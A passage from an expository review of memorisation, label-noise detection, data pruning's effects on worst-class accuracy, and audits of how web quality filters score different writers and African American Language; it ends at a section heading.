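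The cost of failing to fit a single example is the expected frequency of its subpopulation, given that it appeared once. Feldman calls this quantity τ₁:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency, and E is the average over the frequencies it might have. The chance of drawing a subpopulation exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is an average of α weighted toward the frequencies most likely to produce a single appearance.

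Feldman calculates how much error a model adds by not fitting rare examples, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one that the model doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. Fitting none of them would therefore add about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, guessing would get a tenth of these cases right, which lowers the increase to about 7 points. The best possible error rate in this setting is about 15%, so the model would make nearly half as many errors again. In Feldman's setting, a filter that removes these examples before training would do the same damage.

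The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best evidence available, even if it might be wrong. Memorising a wrong label is useless or harmful when the example has many correctly labelled neighbours that show the error.

The theory assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a true label, that the learner can't work out this label from other subpopulations, and that fitting one member helps with the rest. A substantial part of the data must also come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If little of it does, ignoring single examples barely reduces accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

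Experiments support the central prediction. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), which Feldman wrote with Chiyuan Zhang, defines an example as memorised if a network classifies it correctly only when the example is in the training set. Some memorised images were mislabelled or bizarre, and others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing memorised images lowered the network's accuracy, and many of them improved predictions on similar-looking test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first attempt to test the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

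### What a network forgets

A mislabelled example from a common group differs from a rare example because it has neighbours that contradict its label. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) found a way to use this difference to separate the two. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, does call rare and wrong examples statistically indistinguishable at training time, as Feldman's argument might suggest.

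"Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting" split a dataset in half and trained a network on the first half until the network reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. The paper then continued training the same network on the second half. For each example in the first half, it recorded the epoch (a full pass through the training data) after which the network never reproduced that example's label again.

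In a synthetic dataset, the network soon forgot the mislabelled examples, forgot the rare ones slowly, and never forgot the complex ones, which came from groups that are intrinsically harder to classify. An analysis of a simple linear model explains the order. The second half of the data contains many correctly labelled neighbours of each mislabelled example, and training on them pushes the network towards the right answer. It contains almost nothing related to a rare example, so the network's answer for that example changes only through random drift. With unlimited training, this drift makes the network forget the rare examples too. The network may also forget nothing if the learning rate is very low, or nearly everything if it is very high.

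The method also worked on sentences from film reviews. A language model called BERT quickly forgot "Lacks depth", which the dataset labelled positive.

Maini and colleagues then tested how well forgetting time identifies wrong labels when 10% of the labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 0.94, which they contrast with a range of 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during the first round of training. Their full results are less one-sided:

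| Measure | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times the network forgot the example in the first round | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch at which it learned the example | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs in which it gave the dataset's label | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total confidence in the dataset's label during the first round | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time in the second round | 0.938 | 0.865 |
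| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

On each dataset, one first-round measure did better than forgetting time alone. The stronger argument for forgetting time is based on what else a developer would remove by using it. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that the network learned last, accuracy fell more than after random removal, which suggests that many of them were rare examples that the model needed. Removing the first-forgotten examples improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels, and otherwise did less harm than random removal.

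The team also built a version of CIFAR-100 in which subgroups ranged from 500 images down to 32. The network learned the smaller subgroups later, but forgetting time had little to do with subgroup size. A filter based on forgetting time would therefore be much less likely to single out small groups than one based on learning time.

In the synthetic dataset, all the mislabelled examples came from common groups, and the theoretical analysis makes the same assumption, so neither covers wrong labels on rare examples. A rare example has no similar examples to contradict a wrong label, so the network would probably forget that label as slowly as a correct one.

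### Trends within one training run

Later methods try to distinguish rare examples from wrong ones without a second round of training. Pan and colleagues propose confidence tracking, which follows how a network's confidence in each class changes during training. On a difficult photograph of a dog, the network's confidence in "dog" may stay low for many epochs, but it usually rises faster than its confidence in any other class. When a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", confidence in "cat" tends to rise faster.

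After each epoch, the method records the gap between the network's confidence in the given label and its confidence in each other class. It then applies the Mann–Kendall test, which detects a rising trend from the order of the values and ignores their size. An example passes if every gap is rising at the 1% significance level. Pan and colleagues add the passing examples to those an existing method has already selected.

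Across eight combinations of dataset and error type, adding confidence tracking to a method that splits examples into two groups by loss raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 78.5%. On CIFAR-100, the method kept an average of 82% of correctly labelled examples, up from 69%. The largest accuracy gain, from 65.3% to 68.8%, came when 40% of CIFAR-100's labels had been changed to a similar class. Such errors resemble one another, so a network fits them quickly and their loss is less useful for identifying them. The recovered images looked more varied than the others, with apples in unusual settings and rockets at different stages of launch, but the researchers didn't measure how many came from rare subgroups.

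Yuan and colleagues used learning time instead, recording when a network first gave the dataset's label for several epochs in a row. Of the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images that took longest to learn, 91.8% were mislabelled, against 42.6% of the 5,000 with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues found that late-learned examples are often valuable, but Yuan and colleagues' dataset had four times the share of wrong labels, so a slowly learned example was much more likely to be an error. Using Yuan and colleagues' method to reduce the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20% also removed 8% of the correctly labelled examples, including, they acknowledge, some from rare subclasses.

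*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a network's uncertainty with its agreement with the label. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Hard and mislabelled images can have almost identical entropy throughout training, so the researchers count the entropy as positive when the network's top prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then add up the values over all epochs. A hard but correctly labelled image starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled image usually stays negative. To set the threshold, the researchers give some images a label that doesn't exist in the dataset and use the average total for those images.

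On CIFAR-100N, which contains real annotator mistakes, this method found wrong labels with an F1 score of 81.4%. The method based on splitting losses into two groups scored 63.8%, and the best older method scored 79.2%. Errors were harder to find when they were rarer. On skin-lesion images with realistic mistakes, the F1 score was 79.9% when half the labels were wrong but only 47.8% when a tenth were. At the lower error rate, the method must have missed many errors, flagged many correct images, or both.

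These methods work best when a network can learn an example's label from similar examples. If an image is unique, the network may match its label only by memorising it late in training, as it does with a wrong label, so the trend is little help in telling the two apart.

### What carries over to web text

The next token is the nearest thing a web page has to a label that could be wrong. A language model's perplexity on a page rises with its average next-token loss, so keeping only low-perplexity pages amounts to applying the small-loss rule to text.

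CCNet's head was more useful than its tail, but later evidence on perplexity pruning suggests that the most predictable text isn't always the best to keep. *When Less is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on different slices of Common Crawl. Pruning worked best when it kept pages of middling perplexity rather than those with the lowest. With the best settings, a model trained on as little as 30% of the data beat one trained on all of it.

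The best slice also depends on the collection. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a model with 125 million parameters to select data for models with 1 and 3 billion. On the Pile, which combines web pages with books, code and scientific papers, the high-perplexity half gave the best benchmark results. On Dolma, which is drawn mostly from the web, the middle half did, possibly because a large web crawl has more garbled text at the high-perplexity end. Pruning also increased the share of general web pages and reduced the share of code and scientific papers. The pruned models did better on benchmarks but worse at predicting text from the original collection.

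These results show the first place where the analogy with labels fails. A very low loss in a labelled dataset usually means that the label is right, but very predictable text on the web includes cookie notices, legal boilerplate and templated product listings. Junk therefore occurs at both ends of the perplexity scale, and at the high end it is mixed with unusual writing. Filtering out both ends removes more junk but does not separate garbled text from a poem or a specialist's notes.

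A wrong label is also a matter of fact, so researchers can count how many mislabelled dogs a method finds. What counts as noise in web text depends on what the developer wants. A forum argument about bee mites has no correct label to check against, so developers usually judge a text filter by the benchmark scores of the models trained on its output.

The methods that separate rare from wrong examples also need information that most text filters don't collect. They track an example over many epochs, while a perplexity filter usually scores each page once with a finished model. DCLM's scorer estimates a likelihood ratio and doesn't use a language model's loss. Both kinds of filter give each page a single score, which can't show change during training. A developer could save copies of a small model during training and compare their losses on each page, but that would take more computing time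 than one pass with a fastText classifier.

Even then, second-split forgetting might not protect all rare text equally. In Maini and colleagues' analysis, a network remembers rare examples longer because nothing in the second half of the data contradicts them. This might hold for the beekeepers' thread, since few other pages mention mites. But a minority dialect shares most of its vocabulary with the standard language. Where the grammar differs, standard pages train the model to expect other words, much as correctly labelled neighbours contradict a wrong label. A forgetting test might therefore treat a dialect page as an error. This is conjecture, because Maini and colleagues tested only labelled data.

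## Which classes lose accuracy when data is pruned by score?

Labelled images also let researchers measure how pruning by score affects a model's accuracy on each class. They train one network on the whole dataset and another on the selected part, then compare the two class by class. The key figure is worst-class accuracy, a network's accuracy on the class where it does worst, because average accuracy can hide a failure on a single class. For example, if a network's accuracy on one of CIFAR-100's 100 classes fell from 36% to zero, that alone would lower its average accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points, but its worst-class accuracy would be zero.

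Most of the evidence comes from research on data pruning, which ranks the examples in a labelled dataset and removes those that seem least useful. Pruning usually does the opposite of a quality filter, removing easy examples as redundant and keeping the hard ones, because researchers assume that most labels are right.

### Which classes the scores remove

Pruning methods train a preliminary network on all the data and use its behaviour to score each example. A forgetting count is the number of times the network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced EL2N, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer early in training. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for the correct one gives a score of 0.14, and 0.2 gives 1.13. EL2N approximates GraNd, which measures the size of an example's gradient. Dynamic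 uncertainty measures how much the network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates between epochs. All four methods keep the highest-scoring examples.

*DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared these scores with random pruning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and the smaller TinyImageNet. Dynamic uncertainty arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its accuracy on the worst class was very poor. When it cut CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, some classes had no images left, whereas an even cut would have left 50 in each. It also removed the most images from the classes that were already hardest for a network trained on the full dataset. One possible reason is that the network's confidence on the hardest images stays low throughout training, so it fluctuates little and the images get low scores.

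Pruning by the other scores tended to remove more from the easy classes, but this didn't reliably protect the weak ones. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, on CIFAR-100, in per cent. A network trained on all the data scored 70.0 and 35.8. DRoP is the team's own method.

| Method | 80% of data kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
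| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
| Forgetting count | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| DRoP | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

Pruning with GraNd raised worst-class accuracy when it removed 20% of the data, but when it removed 70%, worst-class accuracy fell to half of what random pruning achieved. The team set aside half of the test images for validation, which left about 50 per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by about two percentage points. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

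### A model with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to explain why removing more of the easy classes may not help the hard ones. Each example is a single number. The easy class follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the hard class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classes are equally common. The classifier is a cut at some value t, which assigns everything below it to the easy class and everything above it to the hard class. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the error rates are:

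easy-class error = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard-class error = Φ(t − 1)

The average error is lowest where the two density curves cross, at t = −0.17. Moving the cut slightly from there would add as many errors in one class as it removed from the other. At that cut, the easy class has an error rate of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%, for an average of 8.5%. The error rate of the worst class is lowest at t = −0.33, which is 1.33 standard deviations from both means. Both classes then have an error rate of 9.1%.

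Training that minimises average error will produce this second cut if the class shares change. At −0.33, the density of the easy class is twice that of the hard class, because its curve is half as wide. Halving the number of easy examples relative to hard ones cancels this difference, so the curves now cross at −0.33. In general, this training gives the lowest worst-class error when the class shares are in the same ratio as the spreads. A developer with 200 examples of each class, keeping half the data, would choose 67 easy and 133 hard examples at random.

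Suppose the developer instead scores each example by its distance from its class mean and removes everything within 0.5 as too typical. This removes 68% of the easy class and 38% of the hard class, leaving them in almost exactly the right ratio. But the best cut stays at −0.17, and the hard class still has an error rate of 12.1%. Every cut between −0.5 and 0.5 classifies the removed examples correctly, so removing them doesn't change the number of mistakes any of those cuts makes. If the developer kept the same share of each class but chose the examples at random, the pruning would also thin the easy class near the cut. The best cut would then move to about −0.33, with error rates of 8.9% for the easy class and 9.2% for the hard class.

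DRoP applies this idea to real networks. It uses each class's error rate instead of its spread, because spread is hard to estimate inside a network. If a preliminary network gets 10% of one class wrong and 40% of another, DRoP keeps four times as large a share of the second class, up to the whole class. It then picks images at random within each class. Compared with training on all of CIFAR-100, training on the half chosen this way raised worst-class accuracy by almost ten points and lowered average accuracy by about six.

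Another of the team's experiments supports the explanation. The researchers kept the class proportions that GraNd and forgetting counts had produced, but chose images at random within each class. This often gave higher worst-class accuracy than choosing individual images by score.

The best allocation also depends on how the developer evaluates the model. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) theoretically derives an allocation that gives more of the training budget to harder classes and to classes with more weight in the evaluation. Common classes have more weight than rare ones if every example counts equally, but the same weight if the evaluation averages over classes. A single pruned dataset therefore can't always be best for both evaluations.

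### Why some tests found little harm

Lighter pruning seemed to do less harm in two studies. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with networks trained on 80% of the images, selected by three different scores. Accuracy on individual classes hardly changed, apart from a very small loss in the classes that were hardest to begin with. *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and colleagues, 2023) studied EL2N and, according to Vysogorets and colleagues, found that accuracy on weak classes improved when pruning left 80% to 90% of the data.

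GraNd's results on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. Accuracy on the worst class rises when 80% of the data is kept and falls sharply when only 30% is kept. Sorscher and colleagues offer an explanation based on a mathematical model of a simple classifier. The classifier learns roughly where the boundary between classes lies from easy examples, then refines it using hard ones. Light pruning leaves enough easy examples for this, but heavy pruning can leave too few to locate the boundary even roughly. *UNSEEN* (2025) also reports that class accuracies moved further apart as more data was pruned, using a score based on the entropy of the network's predictions.

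Every score Sorscher and colleagues tested made class sizes more unequal, whether they removed easy or hard images, because some classes consisted mostly of low-scoring images and others mostly of high-scoring ones. They therefore kept at least half the images each class would have had if all classes had been pruned equally. For a class of 1,300 images with 80% of the data kept, that minimum is 520. They describe this as their standard setting for ImageNet, so it probably applied to the class comparison, though some appendix experiments omit it. This minimum, along with the small amount of pruning, may therefore help explain the reassuring result.

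Even a small cut can remove most of a class if its scores differ enough from those of other classes. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) reports that removing the easiest 20% of labelled texts eliminated almost all the sexist ones, leaving the model with too few to learn to detect sexism.

### Choosing again at every epoch

Some newer methods avoid a permanent cut by choosing a fresh subset of the data for each epoch. One of them, RCAP (Hassan, Khare and Paik, June 2026), gives each class a number of examples proportional to √(p × E), where p is the class's share of the dataset and E is its total loss in the previous epoch. If two classes are the same size and one has four times the loss, that class gets twice as many examples. Within a class, RCAP is more likely to choose high-loss examples, but it caps the loss used for sampling so that it doesn't repeatedly choose images with very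 high losses, which may be mislabelled.

Hassan and colleagues compared RCAP with seven other methods on six datasets. The table shows worst-class accuracy, in per cent, when each method used a tenth of the data. RCAP and the random method drew a new tenth each epoch, while DRoP and TDDS, which scores images by how they affect training, each used one fixed tenth.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
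|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 55.0 | 20.7 | 69.7 |
| RCAP | 48.3 | 26.0 | 68.5 |
| New random sample each epoch | 35.3 | 23.3 | 0.7 |
| DRoP | 11.0 | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| TDDS | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results for random sampling help separate two advantages of RCAP, drawing new images each epoch and adjusting each class's share of the data. On CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size, random sampling drew new images each epoch but ignored class, and its worst-class accuracy was three times DRoP's. Much of DRoP's shortfall there probably comes from never showing the network the 90% of images it removed. On iNaturalist, whose 13 groups of plants and animals range from 381 images to 196,613, random sampling averaged 70.3% accuracy but almost completely failed on the worst group. DRoP and RCAP, which adjust each class's share, avoided this failure.

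The ImageNet figures need more caution. The test set has 50 images per class, so RCAP's advantage over training on all the data is fewer than three images in the worst class. DRoP's worst-class accuracy of zero means that the model got every test image wrong in at least one of the 1,000 classes, but it doesn't show how many other classes had the same result.

RCAP's results don't transfer easily to web filters. A web filter usually discards pages before training starts, so the language model has no later chance to learn from them. RCAP also needs class labels and a few epochs to work out good class proportions, and Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for large language models.

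### Groups without labels

Web pages aren't divided into classes, so groups hidden inside the classes of a labelled dataset are a closer comparison. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets with such groups. They chose training examples without using the group labels, then used those labels to measure the harm. They also balanced the classes as far as the data allowed, so that unequal class sizes wouldn't explain the results.

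The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background instead of the bird. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or neutral, and toxic labels are more common among comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one contradicts the other, follows from it, or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are more common in the contradictions.

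The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, after pruning to 60% of the data. Dharmasiri and colleagues used EL2N to identify the hardest and easiest examples.

| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3 / 67.3 | 90.1 / 72.4 | 80.1 / 58.0 |
| Hardest | 97.9 / 73.2 | 92.1 / 55.4 | 73.9 / 65.3 |
| Easiest | 94.9 / 26.5 | 76.8 / 57.3 | 80.4 / 54.5 |

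Compared with random selection, keeping the easiest bird images lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points and worst-group accuracy by 41. Most easy images had a background that matched the bird, so the selection removed many of the examples that could have trained the network to recognize the bird itself. Keeping hard examples doesn't reliably fix this. On CivilComments, it raised average accuracy by two points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 17. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only the hardest 10% of the comments, average accuracy fell to 10%.

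Scores based on a pre-trained network's embeddings were less likely to single out hidden groups. On CivilComments, a comment's distance from the centre of its class was no better than chance at identifying comments that went against the usual link between identity terms and toxicity. This may not hold for the scorers used on web text, even those that use embeddings, because developers train them to prefer particular kinds of page.

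Keeping easy examples is the closest of these methods to a filter that keeps low-perplexity pages. The two-class model suggests why this can be risky. Keeping only the examples within 0.5 of their class mean keeps 68% of the compact class but only 38% of the more varied one. No examples remain near the boundary, so every cut between −0.5 and 0.5 separates the remaining data perfectly. Depending on where training places the cut, the more varied class's error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 31%.

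Such losses may be smaller on web data. A tenth of CIFAR-100 is only 50 images per class, while a tenth of a large crawl may still contain millions of pages written by a minority group. Web crawls also contain far more junk than these datasets, so removing most of a crawl may do more good and less harm. A language model also predicts words instead of sorting pages into classes, so it can learn much of what it needs about one group's writing from everyone else's.

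These image and text experiments show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls sharply, though they can't be used to estimate the loss for any group of web writers. Such a loss may also go unnoticed without group labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues could measure it on CivilComments only because the dataset records which identities each comment mentions. Common Crawl has no such labels, so researchers who want to run a similar test on a web filter first have to decide which groups to look for and find a way to identify their pages.

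## Whose English do quality filters remove?

Researchers who audit text filters have identified groups of writers by the neighbourhood around a school, by website owners' descriptions of themselves, and by using software that detects one variety of English. The method determines which groups an audit can compare. It also introduces other differences between pages, such as subject and length, that can change a filter's score regardless of who wrote the page.

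### School newspapers and the GPT-3 scorer

The people who wrote GPT-3's reference corpus of Wikipedia articles, books and web pages aren't a cross-section of the public. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note that men outnumber women among Wikipedia's editors and that relatively few editors live in rural areas. In an open copy of WebText, they found that 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. They asked whether a scorer trained on such text gives lower scores to other people's writing.

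High-school newspapers suited the test because students across the United States write them and the team could match each school's address to census and education records. The collection contains 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019. The team trained its own copy of the scorer, which correctly classified 91.7% of held-out documents as coming from either the reference corpus or Common Crawl.

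The team then averaged the scores of each newspaper's articles and fitted a regression to data from 968 schools. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a point in the table is 0.01. Each row gives the change in average score associated with one difference when the others stay the same.

| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
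| 50 percentage points more adults with a degree | +3.0 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Most of these differences are small, but they add up. Suppose one public school has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, in a neighbourhood where homes cost $125,000 and 15% of adults have a degree. Another has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, in a neighbourhood where homes cost $500,000 and 65% of adults have a degree. If the schools are otherwise alike, the regression predicts an average score of about 0.22 for the first and 0.36 for the second. Under GPT-3's random threshold, an article with the higher score would be twice as likely to be kept (1.2% versus 0.6%).

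The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and it can't separate causes that occur together. When the researchers added each county's Republican vote share in 2016, a higher share was associated with lower scores, and rurality and home values were no longer statistically significant. The regression also didn't account for the articles' topics. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, compared with articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Scores also rose by 9 points with each doubling in length. A rural newspaper might therefore score lower because it prints shorter articles and fewer about national politics.

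Gururangan and colleagues measured place and school, not dialect, and had no information about individual writers. When they added data on race, the share of Black students made no significant difference to a newspaper's score. The scorer may still treat dialects unequally, because students who speak a dialect at home may not use it in a school newspaper. But later papers cite the study as evidence about dialect. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, say it found that filters "disproportionately classify text written in non-standard varieties as low-quality". Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite it more accurately, as an example of how developers' values can enter the definition of a quality filter.

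Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with three human standards of quality. For one of these, they scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets. The samples were large enough to detect a sizeable difference.

They then scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on which question the candidate answered. Essays scored 67 points higher than those on the team's baseline question when they discussed whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and 2 points lower when they discussed whether it is best to travel in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and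 non-fiction, and lower even than a collection of fan fiction.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

Many website owners introduce themselves on an "about" page. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these pages to audit filters on a much wider range of text. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and classified about three quarters of them as belonging to organisations. Software grouped the about pages into 50 subjects and extracted a country from 63% of them. On individuals' pages, it also extracted the roles people gave themselves, such as "realtor" or "soprano". The team then ran the filters on one other page, chosen at random, from each site.

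Five of the ten filters were learned quality scorers: four classifiers with different reference corpora, and CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity model. The sixth was the hand-written rules used for DeepMind's Gopher model, and the other four were language-identification programs. For most of the filters that give scores, Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict threshold that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a mild one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a group's pages were typical, about 10% of them would be in the top 10% and about 10% in the bottom 10%.

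The copy of GPT-3's scorer put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom band, based on about 1,700 websites. The table shows some of the roles with the most extreme results for each classifier.

| Classifier's reference corpus | Share of pages in the top 10% | Share of pages in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
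| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

These differences largely follow subject matter. The classifier trained on Reddit links put 32% of pages about news and media in its top band, and the one trained on Wikipedia put 26% of pages about research and universities in its top band. Home inspectors and wedding planners sell local services, which are probably rare in all four reference corpora. Specialised vocabulary widened the gap. Pages that used more of their occupation's own words scored higher in high-scoring occupations, but the same or lower in low-scoring ones.

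All five learned scorers tended to give higher scores to occupations that survey respondents rate as more prestigious. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.23. Pay correlated significantly only with the perplexity model's scores and with the rate at which pages passed the hand-written rules.

Individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford professional editing. The copy of GPT-3's scorer put 15% of individuals' pages in its top band, against 8% of organisations' pages, and the hand-written rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Subject matter explains part of the gap, because many organisations' sites are shops with lists of products. But when pages on the same subject were compared, individuals' pages still scored significantly higher in 92%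 of the 50 subjects. The organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained more strings without letters. The only exception was the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, which scored individuals' pages significantly higher in just 32% of subjects.

National income didn't predict scores either. Three filters' scores correlated weakly with a country's gross domestic product, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out China, which has a huge economy and low scores. This is a limited test of whether filters favour rich countries, because it used the total size of each economy, not income per person.

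Region mattered most for language identification. CLD2, a program the Pile's developers used, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the gap again comes from subject matter, since about 29% of the East Asian websites belonged to a low-scoring group of pages about equipment and production.

To allow for such differences, Lucy and colleagues fitted regressions that hold subject, length and type of owner constant. The table uses their coefficients to compare a page linked to Asia with an otherwise similar page linked to the United States. Each number is the difference between the two pages' scores, measured in standard deviations of that filter's scores, and is negative when the page linked to Asia scores lower.

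| Filter | Asian page compared with a similar US page |
|---|---|
| Classifier with GPT-3's mix | +0.06 |
| Classifier trained on Reddit links | −0.04 |
| Classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | +0.03 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | +0.16 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | −0.15 |
| fastText language identification | −0.19 |
| CLD2 | −0.22 |
| CLD3 | −0.22 |
| langdetect | −0.10 |

With subject held constant, three of the four quality classifiers score the Asian page slightly higher, but all four language-identification programs score it lower. If the other page comes from continental Europe, the Asian page scores lower with every filter, by 0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations for the quality classifiers and 0.04 to 0.17 for the other five filters.

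Lucy and colleagues examined the paragraphs that the programs had labelled as foreign. Some were in English but so full of the names of products, people or places that the programs misclassified them. Others came from pages that mixed languages, for example by giving the same text in English and Chinese. A developer who applies one threshold to the whole page loses the English text on such pages too, usually before the quality scorer has rated it.

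The perplexity model and the classifier were both trained on Wikipedia, but their rankings of the 50 subjects had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity model's ranking was closer to that of fastText, the language identifier, with a correlation of 0.86. Two developers who both choose Wikipedia as their standard of quality can therefore remove quite different pages.

The audit probably understates what language identification removes, because the researchers had already discarded pages that fastText rated less than 50% likely to be English. They also tested each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row. The characteristics the researchers measured explain only part of a page's score. For the copy of GPT-3's scorer, subject, region, length and type of owner together accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

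### African American Language in training corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many, but not all, African Americans use it, as do some other people. For example, "he be driving" means he drives habitually, and speakers can leave out "is" and say "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training corpora for AAL and tested how filters score it. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia.

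Deas and colleagues identified AAL with a classifier that other researchers had built in 2016 from Twitter posts. It estimates how closely a text's wording matches the language of different demographic groups. They counted a document as AAL if that was the classifier's most likely label for it. The table shows the results for eight of the corpora, including C4, an older cleaned version of Common Crawl.

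| Corpus | Documents flagged as AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama, first version | 0.007% |
| DCLM's filtered dataset | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

RedPajama-v2 has the lightest filtering of these corpora and the highest flagged share, but that share is uncertain. Its 99% confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.27%, while the document counts printed beside it imply nearly 0.4%. Differences between corpora may also reflect what their developers collected, not only what they filtered out. The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is more informative, because FineWeb-Edu's scorer selected its pages from FineWeb. The flagged share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb.

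The main weakness of these figures is that the detector often mislabels texts as AAL. Three AAL speakers who had studied linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4, most of them with high AAL probabilities. They found AAL features in 45% of texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. This proportion fell as the probability rose, to 23% for texts above 0.9. Weighted by the number of documents at each level, the overall proportion is about 42%. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The annotators also recognised other varieties of English, including Hawaiian Creole.

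If the detector is equally inaccurate elsewhere, the true shares could be less than half of those in the table, although it may also have missed some AAL. The errors also affect the comparison with FineWeb-Edu, because an educational scorer should remove lists of search terms. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore come from removing junk that the detector had mistaken for AAL.

Counting something this rare requires an extremely low error rate on ordinary text. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which studies the data used to train chatbots after pretraining, takes a more careful approach. It searches for particular grammatical features of AAL and Singlish, and estimates the rate of false alarms by running the same search on instructions written in plain English. The search flagged 0.03% of those instructions, which is a low rate but equals the whole AAL share that Deas and colleagues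 report for FineWeb.

#### The test of 16 filters

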